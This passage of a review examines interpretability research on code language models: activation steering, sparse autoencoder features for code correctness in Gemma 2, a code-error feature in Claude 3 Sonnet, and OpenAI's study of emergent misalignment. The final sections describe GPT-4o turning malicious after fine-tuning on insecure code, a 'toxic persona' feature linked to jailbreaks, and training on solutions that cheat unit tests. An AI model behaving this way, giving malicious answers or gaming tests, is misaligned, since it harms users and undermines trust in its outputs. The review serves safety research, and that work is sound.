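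This could account for some of the differences between edits. Renaming types may shift the activations similarly in every program, while the effect of losing a variable's name may depend on what the name was. The average would then capture the first change well and the second poorly. If so, the low score for renamed variables doesn't prove that the model can't infer types without names. Likewise, the high score for renamed types may only show that the edit's effect is consistent. A high ratio also doesn't show that a vector is labeled correctly, since the "name" vector in the two-number model has a ratio of about 9 even though that model doesn't use names.

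Different vectors can also have the same effect, because the later layers may respond to only part of what a vector changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) cites work by Venkatesh and Kurapath on this problem. A vector that corrects type predictions therefore need not match anything the model computes when it predicts a type correctly on its own.

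Steering can even override the information a model should use. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026), mean-difference vectors changed which programming language or library three code models chose, often even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice. This shows that the vectors can strongly influence the choice, but it gives little reason to think the models normally ignore the request when choosing a language.

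Walsh and Barkett, by contrast, could read a gambling concept from Gemma's activations but couldn't use it to change the model's bets. They also asked the model directly whether each scenario involved a settled outcome. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and accuracy stayed near chance. They treat this test as diagnostic because some prompts contained the instruction twice.

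### When a model computes from an edited activation

Shih and colleagues propose a stricter criterion for judging an edit than whether the answer changes. If an edit really changes a value that the model uses, later steps should treat the new value as they would have treated the old one. To illustrate this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves.

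They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which couldn't happen if the vector only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

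Common steering vectors did less well. Shih and colleagues gave models ten examples of a task, such as English words with Spanish translations, then shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They built a vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on the correct prompts and added it to the models' activations on the shuffled prompts. Lucchetti and Guha describe a similar situation, in which an edited prompt fails to make the task clear and steering restores it.

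The vector worked, but only when it was much longer than the typical difference in activations between correct and shuffled prompts, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At those lengths, it had 54 percent of the effect of inserting the correct activations at every remaining layer in Qwen, and 82 percent in Llama. When it was scaled down to the typical difference, it had less than 2 percent of that effect, and inserting the correct activation at the steered layer alone did no better. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked better than the one built for the task, though a random vector had less effect. Only the vector built for the task worked in Llama. Shih and colleagues examined one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this is.

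The type-prediction experiment compares well on the size of its activation changes. Lucchetti and Guha added the average difference without enlarging it, and an average vector can't be longer than the typical difference. Steering five layers could bring the total close to five times the natural difference, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. But in TypeScript, steering a single layer worked almost as well for renamed types. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on a very large change, though the gains from steering several layers on other edits could.

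But the experiment doesn't meet the stricter criterion, because it ends once the model predicts a type. A stronger test would change the activations to represent `config` as a string instead of a dictionary, then have the model continue the function. If the model uses that representation, it should start writing string operations such as `config.lower()`.

### Concepts shared across programming languages

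The transfer of steering vectors raises the question of whether models represent programming concepts in a common form. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a form in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models translated code between seven languages. They used a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies activations from intermediate layers by the output matrix to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. While translating a Java loop into Rust, CodeLlama briefly favoured words such as `range` and `until`, which are not keywords in either language. More generally, English words and programming keywords became prominent from about the middle layer, before the expected token overtook them.

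They also measured how closely the representations of equivalent programs match. Their score is the share of code snippets that are closer to their own translation than to any other snippet. It reached about 0.9 on average just before the final layer, and C# matched the other languages best overall. But the programs came from a tutorial website that keeps variable names the same across languages, so a model could match many of them by name without a shared concept of what the code does.

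To address the problem of names more directly, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced the names in a function with random strings and compared its average activation before and after, within each language. The activations were most similar in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. Programs that solved the same problem in different languages were also most similar around these layers, and a linear probe was worst at reading detailed syntax there. Yin and colleagues call these concept layers and regard them as holding a common, logic-centred representation. However, their similarity measure doesn't compare matching programs with unrelated ones, so activations for all programs may be more similar in the middle layers.

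The two teams also disagree about individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward steps. Kargaran and colleagues looked for neurons active mainly in one language but couldn't isolate them for languages like C# and Java, which closely match several others. Yin and colleagues tested the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B and found it unreliable. Switching off the neurons it selected for Python reduced success on Python problems by 7.7 percent but on JavaScript problems by 36.4 percent.

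They therefore selected neurons by the absolute value of each neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's error. This identified 1,008 Java neurons in Llama. Switching them off reduced success in Java by 44.4 percent and in C++ by 9.0 percent. The failure to isolate Java neurons may have come from the earlier method rather than from how the model represents Java. Small differences in these results mean little, since switching off 1,008 random neurons reduced success in C++ by 24.3 percent.

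Yin and colleagues also found a group of neurons, less than 1 percent of the total, that mattered in all five languages they studied. Switching off this group reduced success to zero in every language. They interpret the group as encoding universal programming constructs. But switching off the same number of random neurons also reduced success by 49 to 77 percent, so losing this many neurons is very disruptive whatever they represent. The shared neurons may support something as basic as producing coherent text.

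*What, Where, and How* (2026) tries to separate a concept from the words that express it. To find neurons for the `for` loop in Python, it keeps only those that are active whether the loop runs over a list, a dictionary or a range, then separates the ones that respond to the token itself. Its comparison of Python and Rust covers seven pairs of constructs.

How much two languages share can also depend on the model. When Yin and colleagues switched off the Python neurons in Llama, success in JavaScript fell by 77.6 percent, almost as much as in Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it fell by only 1.2 percent. Lucchetti and Guha found that in the smaller Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, steering vectors transferred well between Python and TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. Both Qwen results can hold, because neurons that matter mainly for Python are unlikely to capture what Python and TypeScript have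 in common.

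## Features that signal correct or incorrect code in Gemma 2

Yin and colleagues tested neurons by switching them off, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off would disturb all four, so we would learn little about Python. Tahimic and Cheng therefore used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A feature is one of these directions, with its strength on a given input. They searched Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for features that signal whether the model will write correct code.

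### From mixed neurons to separate features

A common explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. It can give each concept its own direction and let the directions overlap. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model represents loops as (1, 0), strings as (0, 1) and file access as (0.6, 0.8). The first number is positive for both loops and file access, so it doesn't identify either.

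An SAE has an encoder, which measures how strongly the activation points along each feature, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in those amounts to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold θ to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. In the example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three directions above, with a threshold of 2.5 and no constant terms:

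| Activation | Loops, strings, file access before the threshold | After the threshold | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, 2.4 | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | (1.8, 2.4) |
| (3, 3) | 3, 3, 4.2 | 3, 3, 4.2 | (5.52, 6.36) |

In the first three rows, a single feature is active and the decoder restores the activation exactly. In the last row, loops and strings occur together, which also pushes file access over the threshold, and the restored activation is far from the original. The method works only if so few concepts are active at once that they rarely interfere.

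A real SAE has to learn its directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is λ times the number of active features. The decoder could also rebuild (1.8, 2.4) with zero error by combining 1.8 of loops with 2.4 of strings, but the second term would then be 2λ instead of λ, so training favours the file-access feature. The loss is the same whether the model represents file access separately or the program just contains some loops and some strings, so training favours this feature even when the second is true.

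### Choosing features for correctness

Tahimic and Cheng used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The problems came from MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python tasks. Each prompt contained a task description, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`. They generated each program by always taking the model's most likely next token, and counted it as correct if it passed all three tests. They used half of the problems to select features, 10 percent to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40 percent for the final analysis.

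The recorded activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. At that point there is no error to detect, so a feature can only indicate that the model is likely to fail, perhaps because the problem is hard.

After discarding features that were active on more than 2 percent of general text, they picked features for prediction by a t-statistic. For incorrect code, it is

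$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{incorrect}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2}{N_{\text{correct}}} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{incorrect}}^2}{N_{\text{incorrect}}}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, while N counts all samples in the group, including those where it is inactive. Counting the inactive samples only in N inflates the scores of rarely active features. If a feature is active on a quarter of each group, its t-statistic is twice as high as it should be. The highest scores among more than 400,000 features were 5.68 for incorrect code and 5.09 for correct code, and chance may have raised them. The held-out problems guard against this in the final results.

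For steering, they instead chose the features with the highest separation score, which is the share of correct samples on which a feature is active minus the share of incorrect ones. They wanted features that are active mostly for one kind of code. But the best score for correct code was only 0.221, about what a feature would score if it were active on 60 percent of correct samples and 38 percent of incorrect ones.

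The two methods selected different features, so even a successful steering experiment would not show that the model uses the features that predict its failures.

### Checking the F1 score

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the feature for incorrect code predicts errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, while the feature for correct code reaches only 0.504. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged programs that really are wrong, with recall R, the share of wrong programs that get flagged:

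$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The feature's precision is 0.703 and its recall is 0.985. But Gemma-2-2B passes only 29.9 percent of the problems, so 70.1 percent of its programs are wrong. Calling every program wrong, which requires no access to the model, would give a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's.

Tahimic and Cheng don't make this comparison, and it is only fair if the held-out problems have the same pass rate as the benchmark. Their other percentages suggest that they do. In the steering and ablation experiments, 14.66, 18.97 and 83.62 percent of correct programs correspond to 17, 22 and 97 out of 116, and 4.04 percent of incorrect programs corresponds to 11 out of 272. That makes 388 programs, close to 40 percent of the benchmark, and 116 of 388 is 29.9 percent. With these inferred counts, the predictions for incorrect code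 are:

| | Wrong programs | Correct programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | 268 | 113 | 381 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 272 | 116 | 388 |

The feature flags nearly every program, including 97 percent of the correct ones. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using it as an alarm to help developers choose which programs to review, but at this threshold they would have to review all but seven, four of which are incorrect.

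The same calculation changes the comparison between the features:

| Prediction | Feature's F1 | F1 of always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Wrong, instruction-tuned model | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correct, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng infer from the first and third rows that the model represents incorrect code as an anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correctness. The difference in F1 arises mostly because wrong programs are more common. Relative to a constant answer, the feature for correct code does better than the feature for incorrect code. It flags 83 percent of correct programs and about 62 percent of wrong ones, a poor separation but better than the other feature's.

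AUROC, which doesn't depend on the pass rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Both features reach about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance. With 388 programs, that difference is roughly three standard errors. The features probably contain some information about whether the model will succeed, but too little to make a useful error alarm.

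The F1 for incorrect code also rises to 0.986 when the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, goes from 0 to 1.4. Temperature can't affect the feature's activation, which comes from the prompt, before the model samples anything. But more randomness makes more programs fail, and once about 97 percent of them do, labeling every program incorrect also scores 0.986. Tahimic and Cheng instead take the higher F1 as evidence that errors remain detectable despite the randomness.

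The third comparison applied the features to a version of the model trained further to follow instructions. This version passes 38.4 percent of the problems, and here the feature does beat the constant answer, by 0.01. The paper describes an F1 above 0.75 as reliable, but the constant answer also exceeds 0.75 in both models.

### Steering towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the chosen feature's direction, multiplied by 29, to the residual stream at layer 16. They chose this strength to fix as many wrong programs as possible, without counting the correct programs it broke. On the held-out problems, steering fixed 11 of the wrong programs (4.04 percent) and broke 17 of the correct ones (14.66 percent). Applying it to every problem would lower the pass rate from 29.9 to 28.4 percent. A strength chosen by counting both fixed and broken programs might do less harm.

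They report that the corrections are statistically significant (p < 0.001) in tests against the unsteered model and steering with an irrelevant feature. The first comparison is easy to pass, because the unsteered model always writes the same program and so can't fix any. It also seems fairly easy to fix a few programs by accident. In their ablation experiment, removing the irrelevant feature's direction fixed 5.5 percent of wrong programs, more than steering towards correct code did.

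One of the steered programs was meant to count how often each character occurs in a string. The original version was a single line that set every count to zero:

```
def char_frequency(string):
    return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

With steering, the model wrote a loop that counted the characters in the string. Yet the tokens that the steering direction most directly promotes are spaces, tabs and comment markers. Tahimic and Cheng take this contrast as a sign that steering reveals more about a feature than its promoted tokens do. But the formatting may explain the correction. A model made more likely to produce line breaks and indentation is less likely to put the whole answer on one line, and a longer function has room for the missing loop. Steering with a vector built only from the output directions of whitespace tokens would test this.

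One proposal for avoiding damage to correct programs is to steer only when the predictive feature signals an error. At the threshold used in the paper, this would change little, because the feature flags 113 of the 116 correct programs as errors. It would spare at most three of the 17 programs that steering broke, so steering would still break at least 14 programs and fix at most 11.

Steering towards incorrect code failed more obviously. It took a strength of 287, and the model then repeated the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng accept that they didn't find a useful feature for incorrect code using their separation score.

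They nevertheless use both steering directions to study attention. Steering towards correct code increased the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code reduced it by 12.7 points. They conclude that successful code generation depends on the tests and not on the problem description, and recommend prompts with more tests. But the drop was measured in a model that could no longer write code, and the rise came from an intervention that breaks more programs than it fixes. Removing either the tests or the description from the prompts would test the conclusion more directly.

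### What the model loses under ablation

Adding a direction can't show that the model needs it, so Tahimic and Cheng also removed the steering direction for correct code. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Here $d$ is the direction, written as a unit row vector. The change removes the component along $d$ from the matrix's output. As a result, 83.6 percent of the correct programs no longer passed, compared with 19.0 percent after the same operation with the irrelevant feature. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

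The difference is large, but in many of the failures the model wrote comments or nothing at all instead of an incorrect program. Some comments were relevant to the task, so the model could still process the problem but no longer turned it into code. The direction may therefore represent something more basic than correctness, such as the switch from describing a solution to writing one. The direction is also connected to spaces and tabs, so the model may instead have had trouble producing the indentation that Python requires.

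Such side effects are more likely because the ablation is extensive. Tahimic and Cheng selected the feature by its activity at only the last token of the prompt, but the changed matrices affect every layer and every token, including those the model generates. The control is also quite different from the feature it is compared with, since it comes from layer 1 rather than layer 16.

Applying the ablation to problems the model originally got wrong could separate the explanations. If it turns those programs into comments and empty strings just as often, the direction is needed for writing code in general. The ablation would be more informative about correctness if the model kept writing complete programs but made more mistakes in them.

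### SAEs with random parts

Researchers also disagree about how much SAE features reveal in general. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of quality depend on what an SAE learns. They trained ordinary SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The results were similar:

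| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of an LLM in predicting when a feature is active, given its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs still had considerable freedom to learn, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but random directions still do surprisingly well. With tens of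 thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

The evaluations are noisy too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests on one Gemma 2 SAE with different random seeds. He estimated that, for detecting a concept from one feature, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap in the table is only 0.03. Two other popular tests sometimes gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. A more recent probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable, but even it was poor at separating variants of the same design. SAEs with near-equal scores may therefore differ in ways the tests can't detect.

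Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many cases, an LLM could describe these features about as well as those from the trained model. This may be because a random network preserves enough of the structure in text for an SAE to find.

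In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds to the same concept across many different words is therefore more likely to be a product of training. A good description alone doesn't show that training produced the feature.

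Tahimic and Cheng avoid part of this problem because they chose their features by whether programs passed tests, not by how well an LLM could describe them. A random baseline would still help. If the best of 400,000 features from an SAE with random directions also reached an AUROC of 0.6, searching through so many features would explain the result better than anything the SAE had learned.

### Known and unknown concepts

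In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE improves on a probe that reads the activations directly, using 113 classification tasks and mostly the larger Gemma-2-9B. They expected SAE features to help when data were scarce, labels were unreliable or one answer was much more common than the other.

For a fair comparison, the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Under normal conditions, this researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. They didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In separate comparisons, an ordinary probe also did better than an SAE probe when labels were unreliable or the test data differed from the training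 data.

Tahimic and Cheng don't compare their features with an ordinary probe, so it's unclear whether the AUROC of 0.6 is low because the activations contain little information about success or because a single feature captures little of it. Kantamneni and colleagues generally got better results from probes that used more features, so the second explanation is quite possible. If it's right, Gemma 2 may represent its chances of success more clearly than these features suggest.

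Defenders of SAEs accept many of the negative results but interpret them differently. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these comparisons start with a known concept, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player. A probe trained for that concept has an obvious advantage, because an SAE only approximates the original activation and its features therefore contain less information. SAEs are more useful, they argue, when a researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, as when asking what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can provide a list of candidates without the labels that an ordinary probe requires.

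Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested some uses of this kind. SAE features helped them find misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but simple methods without SAEs found similar problems. This weakens the argument for those uses but doesn't refute it for others. Peng and colleagues also cite newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts.

Correctness is a known concept with a label for every program, so by this argument an SAE had little advantage for Tahimic and Cheng. An SAE could be more useful for finding out why the model fails. For example, the direction of their feature for incorrect code favours tokens such as `None` and `NONE`, along with some unrelated foreign words, so a researcher could check whether problems involving missing values are unusually hard for Gemma 2.

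### Many ways to divide the same activations

Even when an SAE learns useful directions, a larger one may divide the same information differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAEs had missed information. Others duplicated existing features and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the originals.

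Features from larger SAEs weren't always simpler, either. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could learn all nine combinations and use only one. The loss rewards using fewer features, just as it favoured file access over loops and strings in the numerical example. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, since no single size gives a complete list of basic concepts.

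A feature may also cover less than its description implies. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had an LLM write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but 82 of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores responded to at most half of the new texts. People who compared the texts blind usually found those the features missed indistinguishable from the originals. On average, features in larger SAEs were less sensitive.

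In the Gemma 2 study, a feature's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents. One SAE might have a single feature for problems the model can't solve, while another might have a separate feature for each topic. Each topic feature would have low recall, even if together they covered most failures. So even if the pass rate didn't distort the F1 scores, the difference between them couldn't establish that Gemma 2 represents errors but not correctness.

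### Tests of what features do

The best recent evidence for SAE features comes from removing them one at a time. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a model's weights to predict which tokens a feature would make more likely, then set the feature to zero and measured the change. As a control, they removed a feature of matched size from the same layer that was active at the same token but had no clear link to any group of words. The original feature had a larger effect on its predicted token than the control did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

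This control is much stricter than using an irrelevant feature from another layer. However, the result follows partly from the researchers' choice of features that point towards the tokens they measured. Removing such a feature should lower the token's score almost directly, especially in later layers. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models had a clear link to particular tokens, so the result may not extend to a concept as abstract as correctness.

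Liu and Deng also distinguish between what activates a feature, which the encoder determines, and what the feature changes, which the decoder determines. Tahimic and Cheng mix the two by inferring what their features detect from the tokens that the decoder favours. This is a smaller problem in Gemma 2 than in many models because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, and the encoder and decoder directions in its SAEs are closely aligned.

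Whether the model needs a feature can depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, where it's easy to check that two SAEs have found the same thing. Removing such a feature significantly lowered the word's score in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time. Features from Gemma Scope were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report such differences even between SAEs trained on the same model, and suspect the training method is the cause. These results are mildly encouraging for Tahimic and Cheng's choice of SAEs, although correctness is far more complex than a single word.

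Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and set out what different claims require. A claim about prediction needs new data and a relevant baseline. A claim about mechanism needs more than a successful intervention, including checks for other routes to the same output and for damage caused by the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. If an experimenter replaces an activation $h$ with the SAE's edited version, everything the SAE failed to reproduce disappears as well. Adding only the intended change avoids this:

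$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $D$ contains the feature directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Tahimic and Cheng's steering meets this condition, because they added a direction to the original activation and left the rest unchanged. Their ablation doesn't involve a reconstruction either, so this kind of damage can't explain why 83.6 percent of the correct programs failed.

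As a control, Liu and Deng's method would suggest removing other layer 16 features that are about as active on the same prompts, including some that favour whitespace but don't distinguish correct from incorrect programs. If removing those also left only comments and empty strings, the large effect would have little to do with correctness.

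## Features for bugs and insecure code in large commercial models

The faint signals that Tahimic and Cheng found may reflect the limits of Gemma-2-2B, a small model that failed most of the problems it was given. Large commercial models write much better code, but their developers keep the weights private, so usually only the developers' own researchers can read or change the activations.

### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

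In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The smallest SAE had about a million features and the largest about 34 million. Anthropic didn't disclose the size of the model itself. One feature in the smallest SAE responded to this Python session:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
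...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelled `rihgt` onwards. It responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it doesn't detect typos in general. It also activated on code that divided by zero, added a string to an integer or wrote to a null pointer. Templeton and colleagues conclude that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect other features represent errors too.

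Two of their examples aren't clearly errors. One calls a function that prints a message `n` times, with `n` set to −1. Python runs this without an error and prints nothing. The other is a program that exits with a nonzero code, which is how a working program reports a failure. The feature may therefore represent something closer to "an error message is likely here" than "this code is wrong".

To test whether the feature affects the output, the researchers forced it to extreme values:

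| Prompt | Feature set to | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `add` without the typo | 3 times its maximum | An invented error, according to which Python can't add two integers |
| `add` with the typo | −5 times its maximum | `3`, as if the typo weren't there |
| `add` with the typo, plus an extra `>>>` | −5 times its maximum | The function again, spelled correctly |

The first two results fit either description of the feature. The third suggests a closer connection to the bug itself, but Templeton and colleagues call this result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt. The model may also have just repeated the function with the more common spelling.

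These three outputs all come from variants of one short function, and the researchers give no success rate for a larger set of programs. The test also uses negative feature values, which this SAE never produces. Setting the feature to zero would better test whether the model's prediction of the error depends on it.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the code-error feature but objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, because a feature is only weakly active most of the time and its name may not fit then. A reply to the post adds that if the code-error feature does other things when weakly active, removing it would damage other abilities.

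The evidence is somewhat better for another feature, which responds to functions that add. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` added two numbers but not when it multiplied them, so the name alone can't explain the difference. It was also active when `bar` called another function that did the adding. When the researchers set the feature to five times its maximum activation on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. Without steering, the feature was among the ten with the highest attribution scores when Claude computed the result of code containing an addition function. This is some evidence that Claude uses the feature on ordinary input, but it comes from only a handful of examples.

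### From insecure code to a "toxic persona"

Templeton and colleagues also found features for security vulnerabilities, but they warned against inferring much from the existence of such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. OpenAI later studied models that had started to misbehave.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. Learning to write vulnerable code therefore isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment.

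Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. To measure it, they asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate model judged whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

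To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of its base version. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. One of these models was trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o and recorded how often it gave misaligned answers. For the 40 features that were best at causing misaligned answers, they raised the strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent. This left them with ten features.

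The most effective of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as villains in fiction. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) that have the model play a character without rules. It separated these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

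Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over people's lives. Subtracting the direction made misaligned models behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the model trained on bad legal advice.

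### Why the persona may be a cause

Adding a direction associated with words such as "killing" and "executions" would probably make any model sound malicious, so the first result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did. The second is stronger evidence because, in the insecure-code model, subtracting the direction nearly removes a behaviour that training produced. But the subtraction could also mask misalignment that has another source.

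Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether strengthening the feature would help the model fit the training data. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the training answers a lower probability. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona without fine-tuning it and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening the persona is therefore one way to fit bad advice during training, and malicious answers on other subjects could be a side effect. They describe this result for advice, so it's less clear that strengthening the persona also lowers the loss on insecure code.

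Even if the persona causes the malicious answers, the model may write insecure code without it. Retraining the insecure-code model on either secure code or correct health advice removed nearly all of the misalignment, and OpenAI reports that 120 secure-code examples were enough. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The toxic persona feature also stayed somewhat above its original level in this model, so it could still contribute to the insecure code. Steering the feature only while the model writes code, and then counting the vulnerabilities, would test whether it does.

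The researchers considered only features whose activation had increased, so they would have missed any that weakened. The model might misbehave partly because it has lost some of its usual helpful persona. The toxic persona isn't the whole explanation. Steering towards it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

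### How well the feature detects misaligned models

In the main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the best features, activations on a single question were enough to separate the two groups. However, Wang and colleagues had selected these features partly because they increased in nine of the same models, so perfect separation is less impressive than it would be on new models.

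Models that they had not used for the selection give a more mixed picture:

| Training data for GPT-4o | Toxic persona feature | Misalignment on the 44 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 5 percent of it insecure | Clearly higher | None |
| Code, 75 percent of it insecure | Higher | Mild |
| Solutions that cheat on unit tests | Higher than without cheating | None |
| Real vulnerable functions from public repositories | Barely higher | Under 1 percent among models that stayed coherent |

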